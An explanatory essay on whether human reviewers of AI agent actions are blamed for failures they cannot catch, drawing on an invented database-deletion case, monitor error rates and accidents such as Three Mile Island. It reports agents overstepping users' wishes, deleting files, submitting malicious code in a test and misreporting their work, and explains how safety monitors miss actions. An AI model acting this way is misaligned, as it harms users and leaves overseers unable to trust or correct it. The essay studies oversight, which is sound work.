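# Are human reviewers of AI actions blamed for failures they cannot catch?

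## How people come to review the actions of AI systems

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making payments. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and keep internal records. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) have a person, the reviewer, check the riskier ones. The reviewer's recorded approval is called the sign-off. Engineers and lawyers often call this arrangement a "human in the loop".

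*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a study of how human-in-the-loop set-ups work and fail, found them prone to failures that are often outside the person's control, and warned lawmakers against "scapegoating" that person. The word implies that reviewers cannot catch many of the failures that pass them, that other people blame them anyway, and that they do not deserve the blame. One of these claims can be true without the others, since a reviewer might be unable to catch a failure and not be blamed for it, or might be blamed for a failure they missed through carelessness.

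### One change to a database

In an invented case, an online furniture shop keeps its orders in a production database, the live one that customers' purchases depend on. An engineer asks an agent to make the order search faster. The agent finds a column in the customer table that the search code doesn't use, and proposes a command that would delete the column and rebuild the table.

Before the command runs, it goes to a monitor, an automated check that scores an agent's actions for risk. Deleting live data scores high, so the monitor raises a flag, which signals that the action should go to a person.

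A reviewer on the evening shift gets the request. Her screen shows a short summary: remove an unused column, four minutes, high risk. Below it are the full command and a log of the agent's work, several hundred lines long. She has ten minutes before the request lapses, and eleven more requests are waiting. She can approve, stop the action, or escalate to the engineer responsible for the database, who has gone home. She opens the command, sees that it matches the summary, and approves. The software stores her name and the time. Nine days later the monthly refund run fails because a finance department program read customers' bank references from that column. Neither the summary nor the log mentioned the program.

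The case is realistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor the AI company built for its coding agent, lists a past incident at the company in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. The form of the request also follows official advice. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. It asks deployers to keep each request short and clear, because long logs and raw data are hard to decipher, and to include useful details such as the risk involved. It also says the system should refuse the action by default if nobody is there to decide.

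Short requests leave out information. In Tencent's coding assistant, one of the case studies that IMDA collected, a dense command for backing up a database comes with a plain-language note that the original data will not change. A reviewer who cannot read the command depends on the note being right. Some developers assume that the agent may be untrustworthy, which makes its own account of an action weak evidence for approving it. Anthropic therefore strips out the agent's explanations and has its monitor judge the agent's actions against the user's messages.

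### What the monitor gets wrong

The furniture shop's monitor raised a flag when it should have. Monitors err in two ways. A miss is a harmful action let through, and a false alarm is a harmless action flagged or stopped. Anthropic measured both. On 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, the monitor wrongly stopped 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it let 17% through. (Fifty-two is a small number, so the second figure is rough.)

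A monitor that misses fewer overstepping actions tends to stop more ordinary ones. Anthropic's monitor works in two stages, and the quick first stage errs on the side of blocking. On its own, that stage missed only 6.6% of the overstepping actions, but it stopped 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

How much a flag means also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are in fact harmful. Write $b$ for the base rate, $m$ for the monitor's miss rate and $f$ for its false-alarm rate. Then the chance that a flagged action is really harmful is

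$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m)+(1-b)f}.$$

Suppose the furniture shop's agents take 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful. With Anthropic's two-stage error rates, the monitor would flag about eight of the ten, along with about forty harmless actions, so roughly one flag in six would be for a harmful action. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, there would still be about forty false alarms, and the share would drop to about one in fifty. Running the cautious first stage alone would catch one more of the ten harmful actions but raise some 850 false alarms. These figures are illustrative, since they apply rates from two different sets of actions to a made-up shop, but with any monitor, the rarer the harmful actions are, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms.

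A reviewer who approves nearly everything may therefore be right nearly every time, which makes a high approval rate hard to interpret. Some harmful actions also never reach her. On the day with ten, the monitor misses about two, and she cannot catch those however careful she is. She can also make mistakes herself by approving a flagged action that turns out to do harm, as happened with the column.

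### Before, during and after

A reviewer can approve an agent's actions in advance, supervise the agent while it works without asking for approval, or audit its actions afterwards. A supervisor can pause the agent or take over. IMDA orders the options by how much the agent may do alone. An agent with the least freedom needs a person to approve every action. With more freedom, it needs approval only for significant steps, such as writing to a database, though the person can step in at any time. With more still, it needs approval only at critical points, such as deleting a database or paying out more than a set amount. An agent with the most freedom needs no approval, and a later audit may be the only check.

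Approval is usually the strongest of these for an irreversible action, because an audit happens too late to prevent the harm. The furniture shop is a partial exception. A supervisor watching the agent live would have had only seconds to object before the column was deleted, and no more reason to object than the reviewer had. An auditor checking the week's deletions would have had time to call the finance department for the information the reviewer lacked, and might have found the problem before the refund run and restored the column from a backup.

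*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Its framework responds in part to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Real-time oversight means halting or correcting a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's AI-written report. Systemic oversight means watching many outputs for patterns and then changing the system, as when a designer notices that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight means enforcing rules and contracts. People doing real-time oversight can correct individual errors but often cannot fix whatever keeps causing them.

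Deployers mix these variants in practice, and automated checks are taking over much of the routine approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how, from August 2026, a monitor replaced most approval requests in the company's coding agent for most individual and team subscribers. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, such as the deletion of the furniture shop's column. Under designs like this one, people see fewer requests, but those are more likely to be hard to judge.

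### Users and employed reviewers

The person who answers Claude Code's requests is normally the one who gave the agent its task. The reviewer on the evening shift, by contrast, is an employee whose job is to approve the actions of other people's agents. The question of scapegoating is mainly about employees like her, but most of the evidence on how people review agents comes from users.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write about users who also oversee the agent. These users want the task done but must also judge whether each step is safe, and the constant requests lead to review fatigue, a decline in scrutiny as approvals accumulate. Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so the kind of request seems to matter. Experienced users shift towards automatic approval but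 interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on an Anthropic study of usage.

This evidence about users may carry over only partly to employees. A user knows what they asked for, while the reviewer at the furniture shop has to infer it. A user can also loosen the settings. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request for approval. An employee probably cannot switch off the queue. But she has no stake in the agent finishing quickly, unless her employer gives her one by setting a target for requests handled per hour, and an employer can train her and set aside time for the work. Gaube and colleagues include assignment and training in their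 definition of oversight. They treat doing the task and overseeing it as separate roles, although one person may hold both, as a radiologist does who uses a diagnostic tool and corrects its mistakes. Their worked cases are hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, so they do not fill the gap in the evidence about agents.

Findings on attention likely transfer better than findings on blame between people who review an AI's actions on their own laptops and people employed to do so. Someone who approves a bad command on their own laptop mostly loses their own work. An employed reviewer is accountable for harm to customers and colleagues, and her manager will have to explain that harm to others.

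### Catching, authorising and answering

Lawmakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what that person is there to do, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop*. They list nine possible roles, including slowing a system down, protecting the dignity of the people it judges and preserving somebody's job. Three roles matter most for a person who reviews AI agents.

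One reason people review the actions of AI systems is to catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues trace this expectation to aviation, where the pilot is there to prevent harm that the automation would otherwise cause. Human review can do real good. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system accuse people of fraud with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. If the two sets of cases were comparable, the reviewers prevented many false accusations, but the error rate was still too high to justify using the system.

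Another job of human reviewers is to authorise actions. Mitchell and colleagues relate this job to the debate over autonomous weapons, which includes the demand that a person approve consequential acts. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish authorisation from oversight. Authorisation ensures that an agent acts with a mandate from the person or organisation it serves, while oversight keeps the agent's activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. At the furniture shop, someone entitled to authorise the deletion of the column did so, but the deletion was still a mistake.

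The reviewer's remaining job is to answer for what goes wrong. When the finance director asks who let the column be removed, the reviewer's name is in the log. There are decent reasons to want a named person. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for it, much as managers answer for their staff. But they mean answering for the agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. That role fits whoever runs the agent far better than it fits an employee given ten minutes and a summary.

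Catching an AI system's errors requires much more than answering for them. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, having control over it, and intervening in time. Crootof and colleagues similarly argue that holding a person responsible may be legitimate where that person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. They add that responsibility can also fall on someone with no real ability to affect the outcome. Being the person everyone turns to after a failure takes only a name in a log, so a deployer can give that role to someone who has no chance of catching the error, and may do so unintentionally. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious failure of oversight, because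 people are responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

An approval given under such conditions is a nominal sign-off, meaning one that is on record but either could not have changed the outcome or did not rest on an examination. The evening-shift reviewer does not quite fit this description. She examined the command and could have stopped it, but she had no sign of the finance department's program. She could have escalated and left the column alone until morning, but a careful person might not have done so with eleven requests waiting and five in six flags likely to be false alarms.

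## What makes someone a scapegoat rather than a person at fault

The evening-shift reviewer is a scapegoat for the failed refunds if people blame her more than her share of control over what happened and knowledge about it warrants, and if this takes blame off others who had more of both, such as whoever decided that a summary and ten minutes were enough to protect the customer table. Blame from the finance director alone does not make her a scapegoat, since people sometimes deserve the blame they get.

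None of this requires her to be innocent. Suppose she had approved the command without opening it. She would deserve some blame, and she could still be a scapegoat if the manager who left her with eleven waiting requests got none. On the other hand, if nobody at the company could have prevented the failure, blaming her would be unfair, but nobody better placed would be escaping. (A "share" of control is not a number that anyone can calculate. It stands for what each person could see, what they could have changed and how long they had.)

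### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the human protects the machine. Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but the idea comes from earlier work on lawsuits over aircraft autopilots.

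Elish calls this more than scapegoating because the structure of a system can produce it even if no one intends to pick a victim. Under the American certification standards that Elish describes, for example, an autopilot is working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. If the handover goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have malfunctioned. A separate federal rule, unchanged for decades, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software now does most of the flying.

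The furniture shop's approval system has a similar structure. Each automated part did its job, so anyone looking for the part that failed will conclude that it was the reviewer.

The related term "liability sponge" means a person who bears the legal or financial consequences of a failure. Elish uses the phrase only in passing because the article is about public blame rather than legal liability, and a person can face one without the other. For example, the furniture shop's insurer might pay for all the damage while the reviewer's colleagues still blame her.

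Dan Davies, who coined the term "accountability sink", uses it in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement in which the people affected by a decision have no one to hold to account. When an airline cancels a flight, for example, the clerk at the desk can only apply the policy, and passengers can't reach whoever wrote it. An accountability sink leaves no one to blame, whereas a crumple zone concentrates blame on one person. A sink can become a crumple zone, as when passengers start shouting at the clerk.

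In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody seems blameworthy. He had in mind machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, so that neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do. Elish is interested in how people respond to such cases, which is often by blaming the nearest operator. If the gap is real, the operator can fairly object to being blamed, but isn't quite a scapegoat, because nobody else had more control.

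### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a blockage cut off part of the cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water drained out. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

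The operators had poor information. Elish writes that no gauge directly showed the level of cooling water, and that the tank from which they had to infer it stayed full throughout. In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the Kemeny Commission counted more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. Alarms were also routine. A shift supervisor testified to the commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 of them lit. The panel showed temperature and pressure, but nothing directly indicated that this combination meant the water was turning to steam.

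Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, warned in a memorandum that operators could cause a very serious accident by mistakenly turning off the emergency cooling. He had studied an earlier accident in which operators made this error, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company sent no new instructions. The commission also found the operators' training greatly deficient and their written procedures confusing enough to lead them into the wrong actions.

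Newspapers blamed the operators for the Three Mile Island accident, and within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it primarily to human error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the cooling on, and it called their action the major factor. But it traced the shortcomings behind that action to the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator, and concluded that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

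Elish objects that the commission still contrasted human failures with equipment that worked well enough. The objection seems a little harsh, since the people the commission criticised included managers and regulators. Much of the press made scapegoats of the operators, but the commission spread the blame widely.

### Air France 447

In 2009 an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In the years that followed, much of the public blame went to the pilots. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter.

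Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs airspeed readings, so it disconnected, and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer protected the plane from stalling. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but he kept pulling it up.

Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover at this point. After that, the cockpit became much harder to understand. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct move, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water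 four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

Some of this resulted from decisions other people made before take-off. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but nobody had yet changed the ones on this plane. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the plane did not directly display the angle at which its wings met the air, which would have shown the stall.

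The French investigators criticised training and cockpit design in 2012, but American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion. The appeals judges found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). In *Les fautes retenues*, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) held that Airbus should have had the cockpit display explain the cause of the failure within seconds, which would have let the crew react properly, and that this negligence contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. The president of the victims' association said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

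The conviction supports the view that others with more control had escaped blame, but the question isn't settled. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal the conviction to France's highest court. "Solely" is also hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding that the crew stalled the plane. The pilots were probably scapegoats for part of what people blamed them for and at fault for another part.

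### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what one operator saw in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. She had typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons, noticed the slip and corrected it within seconds. The screen marked her settings as verified and the beam as ready. She started the treatment, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 she had requested.

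The operator at Tyler pressed the key to proceed. Therac-25s stopped often, about 40 times on some days at another clinic, and an operator involved in an overdose, possibly the same one, testified that her instructors had made an overdose sound virtually impossible. At Tyler, the video link to the treatment room was off and the audio link was out of order, so the operator could not see the patient getting up from the table. He had already received about a hundred times his prescribed dose, and he died five months later.

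Her quick correction had triggered a software flaw that left the beam on X-ray settings while other parts of the machine switched to electrons. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same flaw, but independent hardware circuits kept its beam from turning on in that state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. After an overdose in Ontario, the Canadian regulator asked the company to make the machine end treatment whenever the dose rate went wrong. The company kept the proceed key and cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. It told the hospital in Tyler that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the hospital's physicist recalled the company's staff saying they knew of no other overdoses.

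The Therac-25 overdoses are Elish's counterexample. A *New York Times* headline in June 1986 attributed them to a "Computer Mistake", and the blame went to the machine and its maker. Elish infers from the contrast that a crumple zone is likely to form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, whereas the Therac-25 story came out slowly, after inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The operator's position matters too. At Three Mile Island the operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, and the Air France pilots had information they were badly placed to use. The Therac-25 operator could learn of the overdose only from the patient's pain. Finally, the Therac-25 did not do what its designers intended, whereas the automation in the other two accidents behaved as designed, so there was no obvious defect to blame.

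The dates fit the timing condition less well than Elish suggests. Elish puts nearly two years between the first overdose and the publicity, but in Leveson and Turner's timeline the gap is only about a year. The manufacturer's inquiries had mostly led to denials. That changed after a second overdose at Tyler in April 1986, with the same operator at the console. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the sequence until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. Within three weeks the US Food and Drug Administration had declared the machine defective. Reproducing the fault probably protected her more than the passage of time.

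A reviewer of AI actions may not have that protection. The furniture shop's engineers could replay the evening as often as they liked and find that the agent, the monitor and the approval screen all worked as intended. On Elish's conditions, that failure looks more like Three Mile Island than like the Therac-25. (Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they show how blame can shift onto an operator, and say little about how often it does.)

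### Operators who did make mistakes

Some of these operators did make serious errors. The Three Mile Island crew turned off the cooling of an overheating reactor. The Air France pilot pulled the nose up while a voice in the cockpit said "stall", and FlightGlobal reported that French investigators cited "inappropriate control inputs" and repeated failures to read the instruments. Elish doesn't deny any of this, and says the plant operators' actions undoubtedly made the accident worse.

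Safety science researchers tend to think that looking for a guilty operator is the wrong way to study an accident. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that accidents come from a combination of many causes, and may have no single root cause that can be traced to an operator's error. They would generally assume that the people who operate and manage a system act in good faith and use their best judgment given the information they have.

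This advice is useful for preventing the next accident, since replacing the crew at Three Mile Island would have left the hundred alarms in place. But it is a poor guide to blame because it applies to managers as well as operators, and the utility's managers presumably also did what seemed reasonable to them at the time. If good faith excuses everyone, the operator is not at fault, but is not a scapegoat either, because nobody better placed to prevent the accident is at fault.

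A person can be both at fault and a scapegoat. The operators at Three Mile Island did make an error, but an engineer at the supplier had predicted it in writing and nobody had warned them, so most of the blame they received in the headlines was undeserved. The Air France case is harder to judge, because recovering from a stall is a basic flying skill, and how much of the blame was undeserved depends on how much one thinks a clearer display or better training would have helped. The Therac-25 operator continued past an error message she did not understand, which someone might call careless, but she was not a scapegoat, because the blame went elsewhere.

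### The argument about reviewers

The charge that reviewers are scapegoats rests on three claims, which can serve as the premises of an argument, with the last restated as a general rule about blame.

1. Reviewers cannot catch many of the failures that reach them.
2. Other people blame them when these failures get through.
3. A person deserves blame only for what they could have known about and acted on.

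Therefore, reviewers are scapegoats for these failures.

The word "these" in the second premise matters because the conclusion does not follow if employers blame reviewers mainly for failures they could have caught, even though reviewers also miss failures they cannot catch.

Together, the premises show that the reviewer doesn't deserve the blame, but to be a scapegoat she must also take blame away from someone who had more control. At Three Mile Island there were plenty of such people. If nobody could have foreseen an AI agent's behaviour, there might be none, and other people would have filled a responsibility gap by blaming her. Even then, somebody chose to deploy the agent with that reviewer as the safeguard, so such a person probably exists more often than not.

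The first premise would be false if reviewers caught most failures under ordinary conditions. A deployer can test this by placing known bad requests in the real queue, with the usual screen and time limit. A missed request does not by itself show that the reviewer was unable to catch it. If other reviewers regularly caught such requests with the same information and workload, the reviewer who missed them could perhaps have caught them too.

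The second premise would be refuted by a record of real failures in which employers, investigators and courts blamed the deployer or the developer, as they blamed the maker of the Therac-25. But timing also matters, because a verdict that clears a reviewer years later does little to help her if she lost her job in the first week.

The third premise is a moral claim, so counting failures cannot settle it. A counterexample would be someone who deserves blame for harm they could not have prevented at the time. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel cannot brake, but we blame him for setting out tired. A reviewer who takes the job knowing that she cannot read the commands may be to blame in the same way. It is harder to say what a reviewer deserves if she carelessly approves a command without reading it, but even a careful reading would not have revealed the danger.

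## Four ways in which a reviewer can be unable to catch a failure

The first premise of the argument is that reviewers cannot catch many of the failures that reach them. In one sense the evening-shift reviewer at the furniture shop could have stopped any of them, since she had a button for it. If she had refused all twelve requests in her queue, the column would have survived. But refusing everything is not the same as catching failures. To catch a failure, a reviewer has to tell a harmful action from a harmless one, and there are four different reasons why she might be unable to:

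- The evidence of harm is not in what she sees.
- The evidence is there, but she lacks the expertise to read it.
- An expert could find it, but not in the time allowed.
- She could find it in time, but people in her position predictably miss it.

A careless reviewer is able to catch the failure. She has the evidence, expertise and time, but misses something that most of her colleagues would catch under the same conditions.

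The differences matter because the third premise excuses people only for what they could not have known about or acted on. That clearly covers reviewers who lacked the evidence. It applies less well to reviewers who missed a failure that people tend to miss, since any one of them could have caught it.

### Missing evidence

The column deletion, as told so far, is mainly a case of missing evidence, because the request looked just like one to delete a column nobody needed. If harmful and harmless requests look the same, a reviewer will stop about the same share of each, however hard she looks. For example, if the shop's monitor flags eight harmful and forty harmless actions, a reviewer who can't tell them apart and refuses half will stop about four harmful and twenty harmless ones.

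*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what caused the problems in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to people's files, for example by overwriting or deleting them. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026; 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290, in two ways that sometimes overlapped. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went ahead automatically, so nobody reviewed them. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

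Only the 31 reports are good evidence that reviewers lacked information. The 80 concern people who did not review at all, although Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of requests that a single session can produce. People also tend to post a report when something has gone wrong, so the study can't tell us how often users catch a bad command. One detail does suggest that information was a bottleneck. Where a report revealed whether the user had noticed the problem, 83% of users had noticed it immediately. They could recognise a deleted file when they saw one, but a command often gives no sign that a file is about to disappear. (People who never notice harm rarely report it, so the true figure is probably lower.)

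A longer record doesn't help a reviewer if it is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twelve employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's log when it listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. Someone who checks only the finished work may miss an agent's actions altogether. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a command or reading a file can have effects that never show up in the code an agent hands over. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had a similar difficulty. They understood agents mainly through outputs, logs and other things they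 could observe, and were less sure what the agents did out of view.

Still, a reviewer can sometimes notice that evidence is missing. The furniture shop's agent had established only that the search code didn't use the column, yet the summary called the column "unused". A sharp reader of the log might have asked whether other programs used it. Reviewers of AI-written code seem to do something similar. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they were more likely to defer or reject a change that lacked a clear purpose or evidence of testing, whether or not it was correct. So the evening-shift reviewer may have lacked some expertise or time as well as information.

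### Missing expertise

Suppose instead that the finance program read the column through a saved query, and that the agent's command ended with the word "cascade", which tells the database to also delete anything that depends on the column. A database engineer would notice that word and check what depended on the column. A reviewer who came from customer service would probably miss its significance, and another hour with the same screen would not help her much.

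*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people find faults of this kind. Thirty-six people completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. In one, code for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants found and repaired the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts. The rate was 17% for people who rated themselves beginners in Python, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In five attempts, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault but did not see what it meant.

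Experienced people run into the same problem when the work is unfamiliar. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly for their jobs, and most had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers found four shortcuts that developers take when they review finished work: they treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it did, take passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skim the output for signs of trouble, and trust the agent on subjects they don't know. One developer, who had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

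That developer wasn't careless in the ordinary sense, but reading every line is a weak check for someone who can't tell good Go from bad. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue more generally that the shortcuts are necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems fair for developers who lack the relevant knowledge. It's less obvious for those who know the programming language and skim anyway, and one participant did report reading and approving every line. Most of the 17 participants delegated fairly small tasks, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The interviews show that skilled people take these shortcuts, but not how many failures get through as a result.

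### Too little time

In another version of the story, the log lists every program that has read the customer table in the past month. The refunds program runs once a month, so it appears only once among several hundred entries. A database engineer would need perhaps half an hour to find it, but the reviewer has ten minutes.

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Anyone who found a fault also had to spend time repairing it, so the difference doesn't establish that longer review catches more faults. Participants also decided for themselves when to move on, so those who missed the fault may not have wanted more time.

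Better evidence of time pressure comes from a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of proposed code changes roughly tripled from its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It looks as though reviewers could do only a fixed amount of careful reading and spread it over more changes.

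However, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the reviewers were good at choosing which changes to read closely, or the automated reviewers the company had brought in caught defects that people no longer caught. Reversals are a crude measure, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss defects that nobody has traced to a particular change. The study is good evidence that people read less when they have more to review, but it doesn't show that more harm gets through.

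Shortening what reviewers have to read can relieve time pressure, but short summaries can hide errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary with twelve people, who had to judge whether an agent's answer to a question was right. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But the checklist took longer, about nine minutes compared with seven. The researchers then built a new display around the checklist and tested it on another twelve people. They found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small and the tasks differed between the three summaries, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but saving reviewers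 time did not clearly help them catch more errors.

### Failures that people predictably miss

In another version of the case, the approval screen has a plain line reading "last used by: monthly refunds, 21 days ago". The reviewer can read and understand it in a few seconds, but she has seen forty similar lines that evening, none of which mattered, and she approves the request. When the shop tries the same request on her colleagues, most of them approve it too.

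Each of these reviewers could have caught the problem, so "cannot" is a strange word for this case, but nobody can rely on them to catch it. Publishers hire proofreaders for a similar reason, since most authors can see a typing error in their own book but will still miss some. Likely causes include review fatigue and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of a warning, despite other available evidence.

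The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the hidden faults, even though they did at least one check beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 attempts. In 23 of these 65, the check was generic, such as running the supplied example again, and was unlikely to expose the fault. They also didn't realise how little they had checked. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

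A reviewer who missed the line about monthly refunds was probably careless if nine in ten colleagues catch it, but if only two in ten do, the fault lies mostly with the task. No obvious cut-off separates these cases. A reviewer can also be careless at a task that most people fail, for instance by not looking at the screen.

Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers shows how hard it can be to tell carelessness from inability. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. It would be odd to call these developers careless in general. Some of the actions may also have been so harmless that a quick approval was sensible, and the survey does not show that any of them led to damage. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions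 this way, so knowing the danger is apparently not enough to prevent quick approvals.

### What reviewers do catch

People do catch serious failures, including ones an agent caused without being asked to. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project, and a human maintainer spotted it and refused to approve it, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute credits human judgment with helping to prevent harm, but adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

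A project's maintainer is normally in a much better position than the evening-shift reviewer. Maintainers can read the proposed code itself, they know the project, and they can usually leave a request open for as long as they like. So the refusal is evidence against any claim that people are hopeless at reviewing agents, but it is weak evidence of what a reviewer can catch with only a summary and ten minutes.

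Laboratory results also suggest that people can improve. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had turned out before they started the next three. The share of hidden faults they repaired rose from 28% to 51% between the two rounds. Practice may explain some of this, and people who learn they missed a fault in an experiment have good reason to suspect another. But since the miss rate fell this much in one session, it is not a fixed limit on what reviewers can do.

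### What each kind of inability calls for

When the evidence is missing, the reviewer needs better information, and a cleverer reviewer looking at the same screen would have little advantage. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes and shows which files they affect before they become permanent. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent saw the damage and undid it, and in the other three the changes waited for the user's decision. These results don't show whether users would decide correctly. The furniture shop could similarly show the reviewer every program that has recently read a column whenever there is a request to delete it.

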